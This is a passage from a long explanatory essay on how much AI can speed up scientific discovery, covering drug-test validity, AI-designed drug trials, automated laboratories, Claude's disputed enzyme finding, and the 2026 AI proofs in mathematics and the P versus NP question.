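| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
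| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 2.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.95 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

With a correlation of 0.4, the company has to test a million compounds to do as well as it would by testing 1,000 with a correlation of 0.6. Testing more compounds mainly finds more of those that score well by luck or for irrelevant reasons.

This gives some support to the view that greater intelligence would speed up discovery. Choosing a better test, or seeing that a popular one is misleading, takes good judgement, which could prevent many failed trials. An AI that predicted results in humans slightly better than today's animal tests do would be more useful than a vast number of laboratory robots.

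But checking whether the new test really is better requires results from humans. To distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.4 with reasonable confidence, researchers would need about 500 drugs whose effects in patients they already know. Most diseases have far fewer such drugs. Scannell and Bosley remark that many people in the industry would regard such differences as small or unknowable. Old trials can supply some of the data without more waiting, but testing an AI on drugs whose results were in its training data would prove little.

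Skipping this step can do serious harm. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. A trial then compared two of the drugs with a placebo in 1,498 patients. The drugs had suppressed the irregular beats, but 63 of the patients who took them died, compared with 26 of those on the placebo.

Researchers successfully used a short cut to test the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer. The cancer usually takes more than ten years to develop, so regulators approved the vaccine in 2006 on evidence that it prevented abnormal growths that can turn into cancer. In 2020 a Swedish study of 1.7 million women found 88% less cervical cancer among those vaccinated before age 17 than among unvaccinated women. The indirect measure saved well over a decade, but researchers could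 trust it only because they had spent decades studying how the growths become cancer.

Scannell and Bosley suspect that the best tests become less needed because they lead to effective treatments. Tests in infected mice predicted well which antibiotics would cure people, so chemists soon found many effective ones and the need for more declined. The diseases still without good treatments tend to be those for which nobody has a good test. If so, past successes would lead people to underestimate how hard the remaining problems are.

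### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

The trials so far suggest that AI helps most with the early stages. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues collected the results for drugs from companies built around AI. In phase 1, 21 of 24 drugs (88%) succeeded, compared with 52% for drugs in general. In phase 2, 4 of 10 (40%) succeeded, compared with 29%. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, so its result suggests that AI is good at avoiding compounds that the body handles badly. The phase 2 result is very weak evidence that AI helps, because ten drugs would produce at least four successes about a third of the time even if AI made no difference.

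The best-known example is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually fills the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. The company says it had a compound ready for final animal tests within about 18 months, compared with the usual 4.5 years. *Nature Medicine* published results from patients in June 2025, more than four years after the compound was ready for those tests.

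In that trial, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average, while the 17 on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging for a disease that normally only gets worse. But the groups were so small that the true change could plausibly be a gain of anywhere from 11 to 186 millilitres on the highest dose, and anything from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 on the placebo. The trials that led to the approval of nintedanib, an older drug for the same disease, followed 1,066 patients for a year.

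Other candidates have failed where drugs usually do, in trials of whether they work in patients. BenevolentAI's eczema cream was safe in a 91-patient trial but did not relieve itching or inflammation. In 2025, Recursion dropped a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain after longer treatment of patients from its 62-person trial did not confirm early signs of benefit. AI had helped choose the biological target or the compound in both cases, and the choice looked sound until it was tested in patients.

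Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has gone further. Its developers, Nimbus and Schrödinger, used physics simulations and machine learning to decide which molecules to make. In December 2025 its current owner, Takeda, announced that the drug had worked in two phase 3 trials with about 1,800 patients. The protein it blocks was already a proven target, because another company's drug against it had won approval in 2022. The computational task was to find a better molecule for a known purpose, which is much easier than working out what causes a disease.

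## Can automated laboratories make experiments fast enough?

Many laboratory experiments take only hours, unlike drug trials, which have to wait for patients' bodies to respond. Much of the delay in laboratory work comes from the time people take to prepare samples, run instruments and decide what to try next. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment, robots run it, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Researchers have built such laboratories to work on batteries, solar cells, catalysts and proteins. These laboratories can reduce the number of experiments needed and the time between them, but usually not the time each one takes.

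### How the software chooses an experiment

Suppose a chemist wants to know which temperature gives the highest yield of a product. She can test eleven temperatures, from 100 to 200 °C in steps of ten, and each trial takes a day. She has tried 100, 150 and 200 °C and obtained yields of 20%, 60% and 50%.

A statistical model then predicts the yield at each remaining temperature and estimates how far off each prediction might be. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar temperatures give similar yields. Its uncertainty is small close to a temperature that she has tried and larger further away. With typical settings, it gives these figures:

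| Temperature (°C) | Predicted yield (%) | Uncertainty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 25 | 7 | 32 |
| 120 | 34 | 11 | 45 |
| 130 | 45 | 11 | 56 |
| 140 | 54 | 7 | 61 |
| 160 | 61 | 7 | 68 |
| 170 | 59 | 11 | 70 |
| 180 | 56 | 11 | 67 |
| 190 | 53 | 7 | 60 |

Next, a rule determines which experiment to run. A common rule adds the uncertainty to the predicted yield at each temperature and selects the temperature with the highest sum, here 170 °C. The predicted yield is slightly higher at 160 °C, but the chemist knows less about 170 °C, so she could learn more from a trial there. Robots run the trial, the model recalculates all its predictions with the new result, and the cycle starts again.

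If the program finds the best temperature in six trials instead of eleven, the chemist saves five days. Each trial still takes a day, and the program needs its result before choosing the next one. A chemist with eleven furnaces could try all eleven temperatures in one day. The program is more useful when there are too many combinations to try at once, such as the 14,641 produced by four variables with eleven settings each.

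### How much faster, and compared with what

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 33 measurements of how much this kind of software helps. Each is an acceleration factor, the number of experiments a reference strategy needs divided by the number the software needs to do equally well. The median was 6, and they ranged from 1.3 to 100.

The most common reference strategy was to pick experiments at random. A random search needs about 69 trials to have an even chance of hitting one of the best 1% of settings, and a factor of six would reduce that to about 12. Adesiji and colleagues found that the factor tends to rise with the number of variables. Grouping their 33 results shows how uneven the rise is:

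| Number of variables | Results | Median factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 7 | 2.5 | 1.3–25 |
| 4 | 13 | 10 | 1.4–100 |
| 5–7 | 9 | 5 | 2–61 |
| 8–10 | 4 | 11.5 | 5–37.5 |

The results are hard to compare because the studies compared their software with different strategies, such as a regular grid of settings or another program that was already good. The reduction in experiments also depends on the target. In one search for tough plastic structures, the software needed 18 times fewer experiments than a grid to match the grid's best result, but 56 times fewer to reach its own best result.

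Comparisons with people are more informative, because few chemists choose experiments at random, but few such comparisons exist. In a simple search for the best temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten. A harder test, with ten variables, compared the software with 50 expert chemists at improving the yield of a reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, probably because they could use their knowledge of chemistry. By the fifteenth experiment the software had overtaken them on average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

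Most of the studies made the comparison by replaying the search on a table of old results, which is quick but leaves out the faults and delays of a real laboratory. The benefit peaks after about 10 to 20 experiments per variable, then shrinks as even a random search starts to catch up.

These factors are all ratios of numbers of experiments rather than of time spent. A sixfold reduction in experiments saves five-sixths of the time only if the experiments must be done one after another under both strategies and take equally long.

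### A-Lab and its 36 materials

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders of the kind used in batteries and ceramics. In November 2023 its builders announced that it had tried to make 58 new compounds in 17 days and had succeeded with 41. After a long dispute, the figures were corrected to 36 out of 57, and "new" is now meant in a much weaker sense.

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) chose what the laboratory would try to make. They searched a database of materials with calculated properties for compounds that should be stable in air, and picked 57 whose ingredients were easy to obtain. Programs trained on about 33,000 published recipes suggested ingredients and temperatures. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them and measured the products with X-rays.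 Staff loaded the ingredients, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with faults.

Heating took the longest. Mixing took nine minutes and an X-ray scan eight, but the furnaces took more than two hours to heat the samples to 300 °C. They then heated the samples to the final temperature, held them there for four hours and let them cool naturally. The robots still completed 353 recipes, about 21 a day, because each of the four furnaces could hold eight samples.

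Even four hours was often too short for the reactions to finish, and slow reactions explain 11 of the 17 clear failures. Staff later obtained two of the missing compounds by regrinding the powders and heating them to a higher temperature. Errors in the density functional theory (DFT) calculations probably explain three more failures, since those compounds may not be stable. Only six of the 36 successes came from the part of the system that learned from its own failures, and the other 30 came from the published recipes.

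The dispute was about the X-ray analysis. X-rays scatter off a crystal in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and A-Lab's software compared each pattern with the one it expected. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined all the claimed successes and concluded that none of the materials was new. About two-thirds were probably known compounds in a disordered form. Two metals might have separate positions in the predicted crystal but are often mixed at random over the same positions in the real one. The ordered and disordered forms can produce almost identical X-ray patterns, so a good match is weak evidence for the predicted material unless someone has also ruled out the known alternatives.

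Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, conceded in a reply to the critics that a person could analyse the patterns better, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) explained in their *Author Correction* to the paper that they had meant the materials were new to the software, "not necessarily new to science". They also reanalysed the patterns by hand, which confirmed 36 of the successes and left four uncertain. They removed one further compound because it had been in the training data.

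The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Szymanski and colleagues count the disordered version of a compound as a success. A-Lab showed that robots can make many compounds from a list with little help, but not that they can discover new ones. It took more than two years to settle what 17 days of experiments had produced.

### Thirty thousand ways to make a protein

In 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger search. They wanted to lower the cost per gram of a protein made by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. The protein glows green, so it is easy to measure. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 chose the mixtures, and Ginkgo's robots in Boston prepared and measured them.

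In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments over six months, with nearly 30,000 different mixtures on 480 plates. A program checked each of GPT-5's designs before the robots ran it, and only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. On one, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in the wells. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

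It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Costs fell sharply in the fourth round, but by then staff had improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and had given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software and the paper that described the previous record. The $698 figure comes from that paper, not from a new test with Ginkgo's extract. A fairer test would compare GPT-5 with a conventional search program using the same robots and ingredients.

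The low cost also applies only under favourable conditions. It comes from tests in small tubes, which hold more oxygen than the shallow wells of the robots' plates, where the same mixture made less than a tenth as much protein. When the team tried another of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, a standard test detected only six of them. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein in one system, and that people had to handle the reagents and improve the procedures. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant.

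The reactions took little of the six months. Each normally ran for 20 hours, so six rounds would take five days if all the plates in a round could run together. Most of the remaining time was presumably spent preparing materials, waiting for robots and fixing procedures. The last three rounds took two months, and better automation could probably make the next such project much faster still.

### Proposing what to test

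GPT-5 was searching for the best recipe, but other systems suggest what a biologist should investigate. Stanford University's Biomni platform lets a researcher describe a problem in plain English, then picks suitable tools and data from a collection of hundreds. Anthropic, whose model Claude powers Biomni, says the platform can form hypotheses and design experiments in more than 25 branches of biology. People or robots still have to carry out those experiments, so producing hypotheses faster may only increase the number waiting to be tested.

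Raising the share of proposals that turn out to be right helps more. Suppose a laboratory needs ten working proteins. If one design in ten works, it has to test about 100 designs, but if one in five works, only about 50. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes two experiments on Claude's scientific abilities. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Claude designed proteins that attached to their targets, and in some cases it beat human experts. These results come from Anthropic itself, and a protein that attaches to its target is still far from being a drug.

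Anthropic also gave Claude the raw measurements of a chemical sample to analyse. The Next Web reports that Claude took less than 25 minutes and estimated the sample's purity at 96.4%, almost exactly the laboratory's own figure. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement. But a chemist needs only 30 minutes to an hour to analyse such a sample, so something other than analysis must have taken up most of the four days. Faster analysis would save days only if the delay came from waiting for someone to look at the data.

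### The enzyme that Copenhagen already knew

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from a biology laboratory it had set up that spring. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude found the enzyme system with only "high-level direction" from the company's scientists. They asked it to search public DNA databases for interesting, little-studied reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

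In 21 hours, about 950 copies of Claude found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 for closer study, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. The job would have taken an expert weeks or months. One of the 20 came from viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for this enzyme was next to a gene for an unknown protein and a row of short, repeated stretches of DNA like those that led biologists to CRISPR.

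People did all the laboratory work. Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* reports that they built the system and confirmed that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs. The headline overstates the result, because nobody knows what the system does or whether it can edit genes. Anthropic published the results before other scientists had reviewed them. The enzyme was already known, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Anthropic claims only that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and the unknown protein as parts of a larger system.

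A biologist at the University of Copenhagen disputes even that. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched it. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* names him as Mestre. He said that his team had studied the system for four years, without yet publishing its findings, and had regularly used Claude for the last three. He asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or had drawn partly on his team's work.

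Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It also said that it had not trained Claude on what users typed, and that its biologists could not see those conversations. If this is right, Claude found the system independently, which would be impressive even though the Copenhagen team found it first. An outside examination of the training data could settle the matter. In either case, Claude did not do four years' work in 21 hours, because the Copenhagen team spent those years studying the system as well as finding it.

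Working out what the system does will also take longer than finding it did. With CRISPR, biologists took 25 years to get from the first puzzling repeats to an editing tool. They now have better methods and may need far less time for this system, but they will still have to experiment on cells and viruses in a laboratory.

### Which experiments get faster

Automation helps most with experiments that are short, cheap and easy to repeat, and whose results a machine can measure reliably. Cell-free protein synthesis has all these features. A-Lab's syntheses were also fairly short and easy to repeat, but its automated measurements were not good enough to show what the robots had made. Anthropic notes that AI has made most of its recent discoveries in fields such as mathematics, where results can be checked relatively quickly.

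Suppose a project needs ten rounds of experiments, and people take six days between rounds to prepare materials and study the results. Robots and software do the same work in four hours:

| Length of each experiment | Ten rounds with people | Ten rounds with automation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 68 days | 10 days |
| 4 weeks | 11 months | 9 months |
| 18 months | 15 years and 2 months | 15 years |

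The first project becomes almost seven times as fast, whereas the last speeds up by only about 1%. An 18-month experiment could be a trial of an Alzheimer's drug or a study of ageing in mice, and robots cannot speed up the course of the disease or the ageing of the mice.

Choosing experiments better can help even when each one is slow. If software finds the answer in five rounds instead of ten, the last project takes seven and a half years. But this software learns from results, and 18-month experiments allow only six or seven rounds in a decade. Researchers who can afford it would do better to test many possibilities at once. They can do this with mice, but not with a particle collider, since only one in the world may be capable of the experiment.

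Someone also has to decide what to look for. Science News' *Have we entered a new age of AI-enabled scientific discovery?* describes AI as good at searching "within a box that scientists define". Szymanski and colleagues gave A-Lab a list of compounds, and OpenAI and Ginkgo gave GPT-5 a cost to reduce. Anthropic's scientists gave Claude more freedom by letting it judge which enzymes were interesting, but they had already chosen the type of enzyme and the databases. A wider search has more surprising things to find, but success is harder to define in advance. A robot can measure in seconds how brightly a protein glows, but there is no comparable test for what an unknown enzyme does, and biologists may have to try many different experiments before one gives them a clue.

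## What has AI found in mathematics, where no experiment is needed?

Mathematicians settle questions with proofs, which take only thought and computation to find and check. AI's record in mathematics therefore gives some idea of how fast discovery can go without experiments. In May 2026 OpenAI announced what many mathematicians regard as the first important proof by an AI, and in October it claimed to have solved hundreds of open problems. Mathematicians have taken much longer to check and understand these proofs than AI took to produce them.

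### What theory says about finding proofs

Gödel's question of whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can answer it for every statement. But mathematicians care about only a few of the possible statements, and they do not search for proofs blindly.

Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with 30 possible moves at each. There are 30²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, sequences of moves, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need about 11 trillion years. If the machine has learned to pick the three most promising moves at each step, and the right one is always among them, only 3.5 billion sequences remain, which take less than four seconds to try. A 60-step proof would still take it more than a trillion years. But if it can guess two intermediate results, or lemmas, that divide the proof into three parts of 20 steps, it needs only about ten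 seconds. Much of the skill in mathematics lies in guessing good lemmas, and complexity theory does not predict how often a person or machine will succeed.

The shortest proof of a statement can also be extremely long. No computable formula based on a statement's length gives an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one did, a computer could check every possible proof up to that limit and so decide whether any statement has a proof. Church and Turing showed that this is impossible.

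Some true statements have no proof in a given system of axioms, as Gödel proved in 1931. The Busy Beaver numbers provide examples. The nth one is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine (a very simple computer) with n internal states can take before it stops, ignoring machines that run for ever. The fifth is 47,176,870. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Aaronson showed that the standard axioms of mathematics, if they are consistent, cannot determine the 8,000th. Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic* (2026) describes a rapid series of improvements to this result that people made with the help of AI. By 19 October Elliot Glazer had shown that the axioms cannot determine even the 230th.

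Neither theorem shows how hard any particular open problem is, and a problem's reputation for difficulty is not a reliable guide either. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once people call it hard. He expects AI to keep finding easy solutions to some of these problems.

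### From one conjecture to hundreds

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. A square grid with a spacing of one unit has about 2n such pairs, because each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance and each pair contains two points. A grid with a spacing of one fifth has about 6n, because each point away from the edge has twelve others at distance one. Four of these are five steps away along the grid lines, and the other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Other spacings give even more pairs, but in all these grids the number grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

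On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this. The grids depend on how numbers of the form a + bi factorise, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The new arrangements use the theory of factorisation in other number systems, according to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, in a commentary OpenAI had asked for, wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal. Within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine, human mathematicians had substantially improved on the result. They could hardly have done so without understanding it, so it is probably the most secure of the year's major AI results.

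Most open problems have been harder for AI to solve. Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI systems, tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on 68 open problems posed by Erdős. The model solved two within a fixed budget, and reportedly five across all attempts. In early August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which there had been no progress on the main question for at least a decade, and said that each solution had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them.

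OpenAI's next claim concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven million-dollar prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the equations break down after a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that on 8 September OpenAI announced an example of blow-up, found by 10,000 AI agents. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company had started work on the problem only a week earlier. The prize rules accept an example in which an outside force pushes on the fluid. Whether blow-up can happen without such a force may still be an open question, since *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), which cites OpenAI's proof, sets out criteria for searching for it.

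Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If the mathematicians are right, a week understates how long the discovery took.

OpenAI published the largest release on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. It had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group counts as one solved problem and all the proofs are right, the model solved about 9% of the problems. The success rate in Epoch's test was 3%, but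 that test used a different model and different problems.

The table lists some of the main results that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic announced or contributed to in October.

| Result | Source | Last reported state of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly faster methods for two standard problems, 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths | Two computer scientists, with the crucial idea from an Anthropic model | The two scientists wrote up the proof themselves |
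| The Unique Games Conjecture is true | OpenAI | A computer has checked a formal version, and several specialists have studied the proof closely |
| The Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8 (the Riemann hypothesis would lower this to 1/2) | OpenAI | No outside confirmation |
| Partial progress on the Hodge conjecture | OpenAI | Withdrawn because of a sign error |
| 3-SAT takes less than exponential time | OpenAI and Anthropic separately | Computers have checked formal versions, and an independent review is under way |
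| Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, has a sound mathematical basis | OpenAI | The 1,147-page proof is unpublished |

Some of these advances are very small in practice. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The new method takes about n^1.9992 steps instead of n². For a billion numbers, that would save less than 2% of the time, even if each step took no longer than before. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, though he expects some of the ideas to become useful once people understand them.

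The Unique Games Conjecture is about how hard certain problems are to solve. Suppose each equation in a long list fixes the difference between two unknowns, in arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, and some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations. Under the conjecture, finding a choice that satisfies even 1% of them is NP-hard, provided the clock has enough hours.

The conjecture matters because it implies limits on how closely fast methods can approximate the best solutions to some problems. For example, a fast method published in 1995 can divide the points of any network into two groups so that the number of lines between the groups is at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard. An AI has therefore apparently proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage, including any method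 that an AI might find.

### What a proof checker can and cannot confirm

OpenAI supported many of its results with versions written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. The author states the theorem and its proof in Lean, which breaks the proof into elementary steps. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules. A reader has to trust only the kernel, not the proof's author, and the kernel is short enough for experts to examine.

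The kernel cannot check whether the author has stated the intended theorem. In Lean, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, because they don't include negatives. A careless author can therefore prove something that looks like a familiar statement but means something else. People still have to read the final statement and every definition it relies on, which is usually much less work than reading the proof.

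A correct Lean proof also does not guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations with its Lean version and found that the two do not match. In one lemma, for example, the paper claims a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but nobody can rely on the Lean code to confirm the paper's argument, which mathematicians have been trying to follow.

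Most of the October manuscripts do not have a formal proof yet. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results had one by late November.

### Who will read 722 manuscripts?

A day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of the sign error. The error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in the two that depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Reports differ on whether OpenAI or outside experts found the error. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a formal proof.

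At two weeks per manuscript, one specialist would need about 28 years to read all 722. Many people can share the work, but only a few specialists can judge any given paper. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, spent nearly all her working time for several weeks on OpenAI's proof of it. She studied it with Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture, and other experts. She found the manuscript so badly written that she could not read it without AI help, and at one point she asked GPT-6 Astra to piece together a claim from parts scattered across the paper. By the end of October she could explain the proof in a lecture whose title still ended in "Proved (!!?)".

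Deciding which results matter is another slow step. A machine can produce endless true statements that nobody has proved before, and Lean can verify their proofs but not their importance. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Several mathematicians suspect that the model made up some of the questions, because they were so specific.

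The companies have tried to reduce this burden in different ways. Anthropic paid two experts, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, to write up its idea for 3SUM. Before announcing its 3-SAT result, OpenAI recruited reviewers including Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the exponential time hypothesis. The reviewers wrote that nobody should take their involvement as certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. An advisory panel of mathematicians objected to choosing reviewers in this way because it gives some people access before others. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the panel would prefer companies to publish results openly with Lean proofs, explain how they chose the problems, and fund experts to analyse the results.

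Theorists have begun responding to the 3-SAT result before its review is finished. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) treats the hypothesis as refuted, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) still refers to preprints that "claim to refute" it. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) derives limits on running times from a different assumption, so those limits would still hold if the hypothesis were refuted.

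AI may take over much of the checking too. In the AFP interview carried by The Standard, Impagliazzo said that AI will now probably do most of the solving, leaving people to verify and explain, "until next year, when AI progresses further". Computers can already check formal proofs, and a better model could translate more of the manuscripts into Lean and write clearer explanations. But people will need time to read those explanations, and mathematicians who want to build on a result usually need to understand it.

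### Fortnow's case against a quick proof

In June 2026, after the Erdős result, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that he did not expect people, machines or both working together to prove P ≠ NP in his lifetime. He argued that AI had failed on hundreds of problems for every one it had solved, and that there was a "huge chasm" between Erdős's conjectures and the million-dollar problems. But his main reasons were about the P versus NP question itself.

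One is relativization, which goes back to a 1975 theorem by Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay. They imagined giving every computer an oracle, a device that instantly answers questions of one chosen kind, and showed that P equals NP with some oracles but not with others.

This rules out diagonalization, the oldest way of proving that a problem is hard. A theorist defines a problem by simulating every fast program in turn and making the right answer differ from the program's answer on at least one input, so that no fast program can solve it. The argument works equally well if all the programs can use the same oracle, because the simulation can pass their queries on to it. If diagonalization of this kind proved that P ≠ NP, the proof would hold for every oracle, which is impossible because P = NP with some of them.

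The other reason is that nobody has a way to reason about all fast programs, because a program doesn't have to do anything that looks like a search. Fortnow gives an example from his co-author Bill Gasarch, a mock solution to the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains k points that are all connected to one another. The method calculates the network's eigenvalues, a list of numbers derived from the table of connections, and answers "yes" if there are two prime numbers p and q such that the pth and qth eigenvalues differ by more than 1/k. This doesn't work, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to show that it and the infinitely many other fast methods all fail. Fortnow knows of no general way to deal with them except to simulate them, and relativization shows that simulation is not enough.

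A third obstacle comes from cryptography. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found that most known proofs that a function needs a large circuit use a property that most functions have, that functions with small circuits lack, and that a computer can test for fairly quickly. Such a test could also distinguish the output of a good cipher from random data, so if strong enough ciphers exist, no property of this kind can prove that P ≠ NP. The hardness that theorists want to prove would therefore rule out many ways of proving it. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes how this connection has grown into a field called meta-complexity, which studies how hard it is to determine a problem's difficulty.

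### What the year's results change

Fortnow's more general arguments have not held up well. OpenAI's model apparently solved about one in ten of the problems it tried in October, and Navier–Stokes is one of the million-dollar problems. Fortnow also warned against attempting a formal proof, because he could not get an AI to prove even a trivial fact about P in Lean. OpenAI says its model found the 3-SAT method four months later, on 16 October, and that the company had a Lean proof the next day.

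His reasons specific to P versus NP have held up better. Aaronson noted that P ≠ NP was missing from OpenAI's October list, "surely not for lack of trying". Easier goals were missing too. The list included a claimed proof that random choices do not let programs use substantially less memory, but not a proof of the corresponding statement about time, which theorists have also wanted to prove for decades.

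The proofs of VP ≠ VNP claimed in November come closer to the problem. Leslie Valiant made this conjecture in 1979 about programs that can only add and multiply numbers. The permanent of a table with n rows and n columns is the sum of all the products that can be made by multiplying one number from each row, with no two from the same column. For n = 30 there are about 2.7 × 10³² products. The determinant is the same sum except that half the products are subtracted, and it takes only about n³ steps to calculate because many of the terms cancel. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

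If the proofs are right, theorists can now rule out every fast method of a restricted kind. A general program can also look at individual digits, compare numbers and choose what to do next, as Gasarch's mock solution does, so VP ≠ VNP does not imply P ≠ NP. Aaronson became more hopeful about a proof of P ≠ NP after the news, but Fortnow did not. Fortnow's forecast is still less certain than it was in June, because AI has apparently solved a problem that, like P versus NP, is about the limits of all fast methods, though only in algebra.

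Several of the other results went in the opposite direction. The new methods for 3SUM, shortest paths and 3-SAT are all faster than most theorists had thought possible. This is some reason to trust their other conjectures less, including P ≠ NP, but not a strong one, since the first two methods save very little time and the third is still far from polynomial. The 3-SAT method also doesn't affect the best evidence from Circuit-SAT in most cases. Translating a circuit into a 3-SAT formula adds a variable for each gate, so when there are many more gates than inputs, the new method is slower than trying every input.

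### If someone settled the question

A proof of P ≠ NP would change little in laboratories at first, because scientists already work as if P ≠ NP. The techniques in the proof might matter more than the theorem. If mathematicians could also use them to show that particular problems are hard on typical inputs, cryptographers could prove that some codes are secure. Scientists would learn which calculations have no shortcut, and could make measurements instead of looking for one.

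A practical method that showed P = NP would do far more, because it would carry over from one problem to all the others. The 3-SAT method doesn't carry over so easily. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* gives the example of problems whose solution must form a single connected piece of a network. Expressing that requirement in a formula increases the number of variables from n to about n log n. Aaronson gives the method's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). With n log n variables, that becomes about exp(n√log n), which is slower than trying all 2ⁿ possibilities. A method that took n³ steps for n variables would take about (n log n)³ steps on the larger formula, which is still polynomial.

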